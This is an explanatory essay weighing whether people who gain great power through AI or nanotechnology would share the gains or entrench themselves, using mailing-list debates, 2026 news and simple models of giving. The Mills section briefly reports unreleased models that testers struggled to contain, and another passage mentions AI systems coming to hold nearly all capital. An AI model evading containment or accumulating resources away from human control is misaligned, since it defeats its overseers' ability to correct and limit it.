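# Would people who gain great power through advanced technology share the benefits or entrench themselves?

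## The question and what would count as an answer

The early owners of a powerful new technology, meaning the people, companies or governments that first control it, could share the benefits through gifts, low prices or public programmes. They could also choose entrenchment, which is the use of an advantage to make that advantage harder for others to remove, for example by stopping anyone else from catching up. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over which to expect if the technology were far more powerful than anything the rest of the world had.

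The dispute is older than today's AI. Paul Hughes raised it in *Nanotech/Opensource* (2000), a post to a mailing list for extropians, a loose movement of technological optimists. He was writing about the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that would build objects atom by atom, and he feared that a single firm holding the patents "could very easily become THE ECONOMY". Two days later, on 11 July, he sent the list a fuller version, *Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary* (2000), with a reply from a correspondent who went by Saige. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, also published the exchange on its website.

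Hughes supposed that Zyvex, a nanotechnology company of the time, built the first assembler. Zyvex might keep the machine to itself, or license it to large companies for $10 billion down and 20% of their future profits, and it would soon be the first company worth a trillion dollars. Hughes hoped competition would bring prices down. If a pound of material cost less than five cents to make, a rival could charge fifteen cents, undercut anyone asking ten dollars, and still do well.

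Saige was more pessimistic, writing that being wealthy means having more than other people, so a firm that no longer needed money could still gain power by keeping the assembler from everyone else. (Economists call anything valued in this way a positional good.) Saige also argued that because a corporation exists to gain wealth and power, it would be wrong by its own standards to release the assembler. Saige preferred no nanotechnology at all to a world in which one or two corporations kept the assembler and the public could buy only its products, and probably not the best of those.

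Robert Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Nanotech*, replied that this got corporations wrong. He argued that firms want a return on investment, so they charge the richest buyers a lot at first and cut the price as that market fills up. If selling a billion air-cars at $500 each brought the biggest return, the owner of the assembler would do that. Bradbury doubted that a monopoly would last in any case, because assemblers are small and many teams would soon build their own. He still wanted to restrict general-purpose assemblers to a limited number of organisations under independent monitoring, in case somebody made something dangerous.

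### The same question in late 2026

Nobody in that thread could test a claim, because no assembler existed. Some of what Hughes and Saige imagined has since happened to AI companies.

Trillion-dollar companies now exist, and they matter less than Hughes thought. Apple reached that value in 2018, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the AI developer Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026. Neither company makes up the whole economy. A trillion dollars split among everyone alive would be a single payment of about $122 each, so an owner who gave away that much still could not make the whole world comfortable. The question therefore matters only if the technology multiplies what there is to share.

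Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a closer counterpart to Saige's fear. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. People at the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. One idea is to give outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. This is nearly the arrangement Saige dreaded, in which customers get what the machine produces but never the machine itself. The stated reason is safety, however, and it seems a serious one, since the sources describe models that testers struggled to contain. Some employees also told Mills they fear that executives will put profit over safety and release the models. If they are right, commercial pressure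 pushes the companies towards selling, as Bradbury said it would.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. By Mills's account, the companies' internal models have not yet passed human intellect in virtually every field. No one has yet had the chance to be generous or selfish with a superintelligence, so any claim about what its owners would do is a forecast from other cases.

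*Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the fullest short account of why AI might concentrate power when earlier machines mostly did not. Power concentration here means that a small group holds largely unchecked power over everyone else. Earlier machines replaced one kind of labour at a time, whereas AI could replace many kinds at once. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human work, and if AI does that work more cheaply, much of the money will go to whoever owns the AI. People who lose their wages also lose the power to strike. Small groups could also do much more. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone leading an undertaking that large has to persuade the workers that it is at least acceptable, but would not have to persuade a workforce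 of AI systems. Finally, a developer whose AI designs better AI might get far ahead of its rivals. Hadshar does not treat any of this as settled. The feedback from AI to better AI may be weak, competition may put equally good models in many hands, and governments may redistribute the gains. Companies would also have to grow a great deal, since none today takes in as much as 1% of world output.

### What could happen to everyone else

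"Share" can mean different outcomes that most people would want to distinguish. Under broad sharing, most people receive some of the gains and keep a real say in how their society is run, so they can defend their portion if the owners change their minds.

The case where people are materially comfortable but have no say is different, and harder to judge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar pictures a United States that still holds elections but where nobody has a job. Candidates compete to offer the nicest handouts, and voters go along with it because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and chooses what to invest in.

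Whether anything has gone wrong in that country depends partly on values. Hadshar allows that a person who cares about political rights only because they protect welfare would find nothing missing under a benevolent dictator who could guarantee good lives permanently. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Dario Amodei's opposing view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government, although Amodei was discussing rule by AI systems, not by their owners. Whichever view is right, a permanent guarantee is difficult in practice, because people without a say are comfortable only as long as the owners wish it, and an owner whose position is secure faces no penalty for going back on the arrangement.

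The powerful might also neglect or abuse everyone else. Neglect requires only indifference. Rich countries let people in poor countries starve, Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, though preventing it would cost them very little, and people whose labour no longer has a market might fare no better. Abuse happens when someone wants to do harm or finds it convenient, and her example is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. However, Hadshar also mentions, without putting much weight on it, that autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to torture dissidents. Such a ruler might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

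Of these outcomes, the one where people live comfortably but have no say makes the evidence hardest to interpret. We would see a long record of large gifts in that world, but we might also see one under broad sharing. To tell the two apart, we need to know who could take the gifts back.

### Gifts and sales, money and control

A technology can benefit people even if its owners don't intend to share the gains. Bradbury's firm sells a billion air-cars because that is most profitable, and a billion customers are better off. So the spread of a technology is weak evidence that its owners are generous. But Bradbury assumed that a billion people would have $500 to spend. If AI pushes wages down as far as Hadshar thinks it might, many of them will have no income, and falling prices won't help them. They would depend on deliberate giving, either by the owners or by a government willing to tax the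 owners.

Deliberate giving also varies a good deal. Giving is token if it is small relative to the giver's wealth and done mainly for reputation or political protection. The dollar amount is a poor guide, since a billion dollars is only 0.1% of a trillion-dollar fortune. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), which would be far too much to count as token if they carry it out.

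Even a gift on that scale might leave political power where it was, because wealth and control can easily be separated. Singh points out in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the terms of Anthropic's share sale left public investors without control of the company. They own part of the wealth but do not decide what the company builds. A founder can also give away nearly all their wealth and keep the deciding vote. Wealth does help people get other kinds of power, and Hadshar expects the link to strengthen once money can instantly buy AI labour. But counting only the money an owner gives away would miss the case Saige had in mind, in which the owner has little further use for money and keeps the machine.

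How owners behave also depends on both what they want and what they can get away with. The research notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* list checks that now restrain powerful people. These include formal checks like law and elections, the spread of capital, military force and the ability to earn among many people, and softer checks like access to information and the tendency of truth to persuade better than lies. Almost everything anyone knows about how the rich behave comes from people living under those checks. A billionaire may give a lot out of kindness or out of concern about the tax authorities and the newspapers, and the giving looks the same either way. Present conditions could also make owners look less generous than they would be if they were secure. A company with rivals close behind may hoard out of fear, and might hoard less once it was safe. So evidence from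 present conduct needs some correction before we can apply it to owners whom nobody can restrain, and it is not obvious in advance which way to correct it.

### Where the views part

Four views of what early owners would do recur in these arguments. The first is that owners will spend most of the proceeds on getting more of the technology and make only token gifts, because their position rewards this. The second is that owners with more than anyone could use will provide for everybody else, because they will barely notice the cost. The third is that the outcome depends on the owner's character, though people who hold this view disagree about whether power corrupts, reveals or improves that character. The fourth is that owners share only with people whose work, money or support they need, and will stop once AI makes those people unnecessary.

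A person could hold more than one of these views. For instance, owners might mostly reinvest for twenty years, then give more as giving becomes easier. Still, the views lead to different predictions that we can check. If generosity gets easier as wealth grows, the very rich should give away a larger share of their wealth than the merely rich do. The share matters here because the sums could grow under any of the four views. It also matters what the giver gets in return. Gifts that buy reputation or protection from politicians might stop once an owner no longer needed either, while gifts that people make in secret, or that hurt their standing, would suggest a motive that could outlast the need.

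The view about character depends on whether the same person behaves differently after gaining power. Showing that powerful people behave badly is not enough, because ruthless people may be better at gaining power.

History bears most directly on the claim about need. If workers gained from earlier technologies only once employers were short of labour, or once workers could strike and vote, that would support the claim and be bad news for people whose labour AI has replaced. Gains that came through falling prices would fit Bradbury's picture better. States with a large technical lead are a harder test, because some of them dealt with people who could do little to hit back. If such a state held back anyway, it would matter whether it did so because of conscience, cost or a rival power.

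Whether anyone can enforce a promise to share is a separate factual question. A commitment is binding if someone other than the person who made it can enforce it. An owner who makes a binding commitment while still weak enough to be held to it may have to share later, even if they no longer want to. This works only if the courts or governments responsible for enforcement are still strong enough to act against the owner at that point.

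## The case that owners will reinvest and give only for appearances

The view that owners will mostly reinvest, putting the proceeds of a technology back into more of it, does not require them to be unusually greedy. The claim is that owners who do anything else lose their position to owners who don't. In steps, the argument is:

1. The technology earns high returns.
2. Whatever an owner gives away stops earning those returns for the owner.
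3. Owners who give less therefore overtake owners who give more.
4. Small, visible gifts are enough to quiet critics.
5. So the owners who stay on top will reinvest nearly everything and make only token gifts.

Premise 2 is close to trivial. Premise 1 is plausible for a technology that could do most of the world's work, though economists disagree about how long the high returns would last. Most of the dispute is over premises 3 and 4.

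### What giving costs in a race

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn the same return. One gives away 10% of their wealth at the end of every year, and the other gives nothing. After ten years the giver has 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the other owner's wealth. The return doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both fortunes equally. An owner who gives away 1% a year would still have about 90% of the other owner's wealth after ten years, and would take about 105 years to fall to 35%.

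The return does affect whether the giver gets poorer in absolute terms. At a 5% annual return, the person giving 10% a year ends the decade with 57% of the original fortune. At 30%, the same person ends with almost five times the original fortune, while the rival who gives nothing has nearly fourteen times. In that case, an owner who wants to live well has lost almost nothing by giving, but one who wants to have more than other people, as Saige thought the wealthy do, has lost badly.

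Premise 3 also requires that an owner with a larger fortune can use the difference to take away a rival's smaller one, which the arithmetic doesn't show. That could happen in a war, or in a market where the biggest firm can drive out the others. But if owners can cheaply defend what they have, one with a third of a rival's fortune is still rich and can go on giving.

Some people who write about AI expect several owners with powerful AI to fight this kind of contest, either economically or with weapons. An owner who spends resources on ordinary people has fewer left for competing, so the owners who care least about ordinary people are likely to win. If that is right, the average owner's initial kindness hardly matters. But the process could be slow. If 1% of owners' resources a year were enough to keep everyone comfortable, the owners who gave it would lose only about a tenth of their relative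 position in a decade, and one good investment could make up the difference.

### Who would end up owning everything

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anybody fights. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A hammer is worth less when there are too few hands to use it, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

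Robots that could do all the work would remove this correction. Adding machines would no longer require more workers, and the share of income going to the machines' owners would approach 100%. A person's fortune would then depend on their starting wealth, how much they saved and how well they invested. Small differences in saving would compound for as long as they lasted. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, especially the ones who saved the most and invested for the long run.

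Two details of their account make giving costlier than in the calculation above. First, larger fortunes can earn higher returns, because large investors can often buy into young private companies that small investors can't reach. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the bigger fortune earned 30% a year and the smaller one 28%, the person giving 10% a year would fall to 30% of the rival's wealth after ten years instead of 35%. Second, giving would be hard to reverse. Someone who squanders a fortune today can still get a job, but if only capital earned an income, neither that person nor their heirs could expect to recover.

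However, the essay is weaker evidence about generosity than it may seem, because Trammell and Patel assume the behaviour that the reinvestment argument is supposed to establish. They say that their conclusion holds if the rich do not become "unprecedentedly philanthropic". In their model, patient owners gain the most, and a patient owner need not be selfish. They expect foundations and charitable trusts to hold a growing share of income too, especially the ones that spend slowly. US law generally makes foundations spend 5% of their assets a year, which Trammell and Patel consider close to meaningless if returns are many times higher. The rule would indeed do little to stop a foundation from growing, but after ten years a foundation that paid out 5% a year would have only about 60% of the wealth of a rival that started equal and paid out nothing.

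The economist Brian Albrecht disputes premise 1 in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He argues that capital can grow without limit only if the next machine always earns more than it loses in value plus the return savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips lowers the value of the last. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers want 3%, a machine has to earn 33% a year before anyone will buy another. Capital's share of income might then climb to 70% or 80% and stop.

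If Albrecht is right, a 30% return could be zero after accounting for obsolescence, and an owner earning nothing gives up little by donating. The objection weakens premise 3 less, because the owners who saved most could keep buying out the ones who gave even if the total stock of capital stopped growing.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks that several of them are hidden and unlikely. These include the assumptions that humans, not AI systems, would go on holding the capital, and that the law would respect private property on any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who commented on the original essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, which would leave no human owners to decide whether to share. If people did stay in charge and voters kept control, Mowshowitz would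 expect massive redistribution. If a small group had control, he would expect it to hold on to its power and redistribute something, possibly more than a token amount, but not enough to prevent extreme inequality.

### A rule that binds every owner

If owners hold back only because giving would let their rivals get ahead, they should want a rule that makes every owner give. If every owner gave away 10% a year, none would fall behind the others.

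Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* describes arms races as an example of competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, and gives an agreement as the classic remedy. Owners who would all like to give, but fear each other, are in this position. But owners with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, meaning a desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake, would have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down. Much therefore depends on whether real owners want growth for itself or for what they can later do with it.

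Trammell and Patel propose rules of this sort, such as a high, progressive tax on capital. They also propose extending the foundations' spending requirement to individuals, so that the wealth of the people most inclined to save cannot outgrow everyone else's. They admit that a tax on capital would need international agreement, since robot factories could easily move to wherever taxes were lowest, and a country that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the rest and become too strong to sanction. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would lead people to save less, which would lower wages while workers still mattered to production. Mowshowitz worries that a spending requirement would cause enormous waste, because owners would have to consume things for no purpose. A common rule may still be possible despite these objections, but owners who dislike one seem likely to find respectable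 reasons to oppose it.

### How much it costs to quiet the critics

Premise 4 explains why owners would give anything. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the premise would imply about the size of their gifts.

An owner with wealth W fears a levy that would take a share L of it. If the owner gives nothing, the chance of the levy is p0. A gift of size g lowers that chance to p0·exp(−g/k), where k measures how hard the public is to impress: each additional k that the owner gives cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The owner wants to keep the gift plus the expected loss as small as possible, and so minimises

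g + p0·exp(−g/k)·L·W.

The best gift is the one at which another dollar given would save exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g* = k·ln(p0·L·W/k),

or nothing if p0·L·W is smaller than k, because then even the first dollar costs more than it saves.

If k is 1, the initial chance of a levy is 50%, and the levy would take 20% of wealth, an owner with wealth of 100 gives 2.3. This lowers the chance of the levy to 5% and reduces the owner's expected cost, including the gift, from 10 to 3.3. An owner with wealth of 10,000 is a hundred times richer but gives only three times as much, 6.9, which is 0.07% of the fortune.

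This result depends heavily on k staying the same. If the public expects gifts in proportion to wealth, k grows with W, and every owner gives the same share:

| Wealth | Gift if k is always 1 | Share of wealth | Gift if k is 1% of wealth | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.46% | 23 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.07% | 230 | 2.3% |

So a purely self-interested owner might give a falling share if the size of the gift is enough to impress people, or a steady share if it isn't. Self-interest would have a harder time explaining a rising share, although one could occur if the very richest were more likely than others to face a levy, or faced a heavier one. Real donors also have motives that the model leaves out.

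In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026). Billionaires spent $378 million against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026).

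A single owner with $100 billion of taxable wealth would have owed $5 billion, so that person could have paid for the whole campaign against the tax and still expected to come out ahead if it lowered the chance of the tax by 8 percentage points. But nobody knows how much the money changed the result. The proposal had divided Democrats, and its opponents warned that it would drive rich people out of the state. The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, as LAist reported in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), so the campaign did not turn them against taxing the rich in general.

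The vote suggests that owners will pay to protect their wealth, but it gives little support to premise 4. These billionaires paid for a political campaign, which they would not have needed if modest gifts had already quieted their critics.

Billionaires also put a countermeasure, Proposition 42, on the ballot. It passed and created a new obstacle to future wealth taxes, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). ABC News described such a tax as now much harder to enact in *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). This is a mild, legal form of entrenchment, and it could make even token gifts unnecessary. If a new rule in the model cuts the initial chance of a levy from 50% to 5%, the owner with wealth of 100 gives nothing, and the owner with 10,000 gives 4.6 instead of 6.9. The protection in California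 is not complete, since the union SEIU-UHW plans to try again for a tax in 2028, as Hwang also reported.

### Giving later instead of never

An owner who gives nothing for ten years may be waiting so they can give more later. At a return of 30% a year, a fortune grows to 13.8 times its starting size in a decade. An owner who gives away 10% every year hands over a total of 2.9 times their starting fortune and has 4.8 times left. An owner who waits until the end of the decade can give away 9.0 times their starting fortune and still have 4.8 times left.

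A generous person may therefore choose to wait. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models private funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

Delaying generosity is also a reply to the argument that competition eliminates kind owners. Carlsmith discusses the strategy-stealing assumption that an owner with good values can do whatever a ruthless rival does until the contest is over, and differ only in how they use the winnings. This assumption can fail because a decent owner may refuse to lie or exploit people, or may have to protect fragile human beings while the rival protects nobody. But those handicaps are smaller than the one assumed in premise 3, that a generous owner has to be generous every year.

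A more awkward objection is that the recipients could invest the money themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor with $10 billion and a fund that returns 7% a year. After a century the money grows to $8.68 trillion, whether the donor invests it or gives it to poor people who invest it. If the donor waits, the recipients gain nothing and lose the freedom to spend the money sooner. The same holds in the ten-year example, where recipients who could earn 30% on their gifts would also end up with 9.0. The case for delay is much stronger if the owner can get returns that nobody else can, as Trammell and Patel expect. If recipients can earn only 7%, a unit given to them today grows to 2.0 in ten years, while a unit the owner invests grows to 13.8.

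Trammell replied to Bouchard that people are impatient and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so a donor who also wants to help those descendants should be more patient than the recipients would choose to be. That may be right over a century, but it does little to help someone who no longer earns wages and can't afford food in the third year of a ten-year wait.

Later gifts may also do less good. Bouchard estimates that $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million lives now, at up to $5,500 each. If the poorest countries became as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save fewer than 1.2 million lives. Bouchard grants that this comparison depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow.

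The bigger problem with delay is that, as long as returns stay high, an owner who has waited ten years has the same reason to wait another ten. During that time, a patient giver behaves exactly like a miser, and may die or have a change of heart before giving. An owner who really meant to give could make a binding commitment now to hand over a fixed share on a fixed date. The owner would lose some flexibility, but the money would keep growing until then. Refusing to make such a commitment is therefore better evidence of an intention to keep the money than the absence of gifts is.

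### Reinvestment that helps other people, and owners without rivals

Reinvestment can also help people by lowering prices. Trammell and Patel describe a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Each owner can raise their own income by digging another one, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and the gains go to everyone who uses it. Hughes pointed out that competition had made long-distance telephone calls cheaper in the same way. As with Bradbury's air-cars, lower prices help only customers who can pay. An owner who uses machines mainly to build more machines, or weapons, doesn't make consumer goods cheaper.

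Premise 3 does not apply to an owner without rivals. If one company or government were so far ahead that nobody could catch up, it could give away 10% of its wealth a year without losing its position, and at a 30% return its wealth would still grow by 17% a year. But it would also have no reason to quiet critics with token gifts, because they could not impose a levy. In the model, p0 is then near zero and the optimal gift is zero.

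## The case that great wealth makes generosity cheap

An owner who had no rivals or critics to worry about would give only out of concern for other people. According to the abundance view, very little concern would be enough because of diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of a resource adds less to the owner's satisfaction than the one before. A second house matters less than the first, and a fortieth hardly matters at all. An owner that rich should therefore be willing to share even with only a faint wish to make everyone else comfortable.

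The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why, if each person owned something like a large part of a solar system, less than 1% of their resources couldn't meet 99% of their selfish desires. He could not imagine what people would buy for themselves on that scale, though he was also becoming more worried about what power does to people's kindness.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, for 5% of output to pay every person $40,000 a year. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether that state gave 0.1% or 10% would matter much less than whether it gave anything. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They recommend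 it rather than predict it, and they want people to make sure that the level of altruism doesn't end up at zero, because wealth alone doesn't rule that out.

### A moon for everyone

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to a common worry in Silicon Valley that anyone who isn't rich before AI takes over the work will belong to a permanent underclass. He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything, and that the well-off people who worry about this would be fine even if it happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate, so Alexander describes the worst case as "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

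Many readers disliked the moon example, and Alexander restated the argument more soberly in *Open Thread 415* (2026). If the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and many people getting rich from AI have said they are interested in giving. Alexander therefore expects charity and government together to redistribute enough.

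The share of the economy needed to replace all of today's income is one divided by the growth factor, so it starts out large. It would be half of an economy that had doubled and a tenth of one that had grown tenfold. Replacing only the half of income that pays for human work would still take a quarter of the doubled economy. Generosity becomes cheap only after most of the growth has happened, and people may lose their wages well before then. Alexander accepts this, and says people in the first industries AI affects may have a very bad time, possibly for longer than their savings last.

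The 25% is also poor evidence of what owners would choose, because taxes are compulsory. The owners' kindness would matter much less if governments could still tax them. Otherwise, only the 2% would be useful evidence, and much of that doesn't go to poor people.

### What the argument assumes about the owner's wants

Whether an owner would give away even a small share depends on how quickly the satisfaction they get from spending on themselves diminishes, compared with the satisfaction they get from helping others. Suppose an owner divides wealth W between their own use, c, and gifts to others, g, choosing the split that satisfies them most. We can represent diminishing returns with the natural logarithm, ln, because doubling c then adds the same satisfaction whether the owner starts with a thousand dollars or a billion. A constant multiple such as b·g has no diminishing returns, because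 each extra dollar given adds the same satisfaction. At the best split, the owner values one more dollar equally whether they give it or keep it, since otherwise they would shift money to the use they valued more.

Suppose the owner's satisfaction is ln c + a·ln g, where c is spending on themselves, g is giving, and a is the weight they put on giving. An extra dollar of own use adds 1/c and an extra dollar of giving adds a/g, so each adds less as spending on it rises. The two are equal when g = a·c, so the owner gives away the share a/(1+a) at every level of wealth. With a = 0.01, that share is just under 1%, whether the owner has a million dollars or a trillion.

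Suppose an owner's satisfaction is ln c + b·g, where c is the dollars they spend on themselves and g is the dollars they give away. An extra dollar given always adds b to their satisfaction, but an extra dollar spent on themselves adds less as c grows, and adds less than b once c passes 1/b. An owner with less than 1/b dollars therefore gives nothing, and a richer one gives away every dollar above that amount. Dai's question assumes an owner like this.

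If satisfaction is s·c + a·ln g, own wants never fill up but concern for others does. The gift stops at a/s, and the owner keeps everything beyond that. (Taken literally, the formula has an owner with less than a/s giving away everything and starving, so it makes sense only for people who have already covered their basic needs.)

The table sets a, b and s so that an owner with $100 billion gives away $1 billion under all three assumptions.

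| Wealth | Both fill up | Only own wants fill up | Only concern for others fills up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion (1%) | nothing | $1 billion (2%) |
| $100 billion | $1 billion (1%) | $1 billion (1%) | $1 billion (1%) |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion (1%) | $901 billion (90%) | $1 billion (0.1%) |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion (1%) | $99.9 trillion (99.9%) | $1 billion (0.001%) |

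Several people with $100 billion each might all give away $1 billion. If their fortunes grew to $100 trillion, one might give away almost everything while another still gave $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each person alive. The amount rich people give now is therefore weaker evidence of what they would do with far more wealth than whether the share they give changes as they get richer.

The abundance view can hold without Dai's assumption. An owner who always gives 1% gives a thousand times as much after becoming a thousand times richer. If most owners did this and gave to people in need, their gifts would barely meet Alexander's target for a hundredfold economy. Even a falling share might be enough, because the gift stops growing only if the share halves every time wealth doubles, which happens when the owner's own wants are never satisfied.

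### Wants that grow with the fortune

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think such wants are quite possible. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they accept that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of space, most of those resources will go to whichever wants fill up most slowly. But those wants may have nothing to do with helping anyone. Somebody might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of themselves as possible. Others might want ever more shrines to their own image, or to own galaxies for the sake of owning them, which MacAskill compares to collecting stamps in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

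Owners devoted to an ideology might spend all their remaining wealth on spreading it, and think of this as generosity. Advice from a superintelligence might not help, because people can choose advisers who share their beliefs, as politicians already do. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that owners will probably spend a larger share of their wealth on other people than they do now, but that this is a poor reason to expect them to spend most of it that way.

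The example of longer life is more persuasive than the stamp example, because most people already want to live longer. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) responds to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in whose epilogue wealth from before AGI becomes permanent holdings in space. The response accepts that people soon tire of extra mansions. But a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. An owner who valued every additional year equally would never have energy to spare. But few people today make sacrifices for a year that far off, and someone who discounted distant years even slightly would run out of uses for the energy fairly soon.

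If neither selfish nor altruistic spending has diminishing returns, a person will put all their money into whichever they value more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a person who controls $100 trillion. This person gets diminishing returns from basic goods, but not from simulated copies of themselves. Nor do they get diminishing returns from something everybody would think good, such as new civilisations of flourishing people, but they value it far less than the copies. They spend $400 on basics, the rest on copies, and nothing on the shared good. For a little altruism to lead to any giving, either the owner's concern must be strongest for the first dollars given, as it is with a·ln g, or their selfish wants must eventually be satisfied.

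### How people spend money now

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, prefers to judge by how people spend their money. His *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023) cites 2019 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showing that the median American household spent 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity. Most of the rest went on the household's own consumption, such as housing and vehicles. People today are many times richer than their ancestors were centuries ago, and still care mostly about themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett expects that if AI makes everyone richer again and does what its users want, people will use it mainly to consume more.

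Dai replied that once everyone is much richer, selfish desires should be fairly easy to satisfy, so most resources would go to moral aims. Barnett answered that it was very unclear whether this would happen, since people today do not obviously give away a larger fraction of their income than their ancestors did.

The household figures don't show which of them is right. Dai would also predict that a family with a mortgage gives little, because it is far below the level of wealth at which Dai expects people to run out of wants. And a society that kept giving 3.1% after growing a hundredfold would still meet Alexander's target if at least a third of the money reached people who had lost their incomes. Barnett's evidence therefore weakens the hope that owners will devote most of their wealth to moral aims more than it weakens the hope that they will keep everyone fed.

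Forethought observes that when people learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar, they very rarely move money to it from their own spending. They seem to set aside a fixed fraction of their money for giving, whatever it buys. If so, owners will not give a larger share just because helping becomes cheaper, though the same share would help more people.

Barnett's example of meat also bears on a claim by Bostrom and colleagues. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals, and who allows factory farming while the country is poor but discourages it once the country is rich enough for the cost not to matter. So far, wealth has had the opposite effect. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count. Most people say they dislike the suffering,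 or at least many do in private, but their appetite for meat has outweighed that weak moral preference over a century in which they became much richer. Countries may not be rich enough yet, and good substitutes could remove the conflict.

### Wanting more than other people have

Dai made an exception for positional goods, because the desire for them has no limit. If every owner wants the largest estate, doubling the size of every estate satisfies nobody.

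However, it matters whom the owner wants to surpass. An owner with $1 trillion who wants to stay ahead of ordinary people loses almost nothing by making them comfortable, since the owner would still have 25 million times as much as a person with $40,000. An owner who wants to surpass other owners loses some rank by giving, unless a common rule binds them all. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the molecular assembler, argues similarly in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that very unequal wealth could coexist with a high standard of living for everyone. He is less comfortable about owners who want power over other people. Such owners lose something when other people are independent, and greater abundance does not reduce that loss.

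Drexler also argues that abundance should make powerful parties less inclined to fight over shares. Suppose two parties start with equal halves, and each gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of what it has. Each can accept 50% of the new total or try to seize 90%, and a party that tries and fails ends up back at its starting point. If total resources grow by half, trying to seize 90% is better on average as long as the chance of failure is below 59%. If resources grow a thousandfold, the chance of failure has to be below 8%, because a failed attempt would forfeit a much larger gain. But if the other side can't resist, the chance of failure is zero and taking 90% is always better, so people in that position would still have to rely on the powerful party's kindness.

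### One kind owner among many

Another defence of the abundance view is that not every owner has to be kind. Suppose a hundred owners hold equal fortunes and keeping everyone comfortable costs 0.01% of the total. A single owner could pay for it with 1% of their own fortune. If each owner independently had a 5% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one would pay is over 99%, compared with 5% if there were only one owner.

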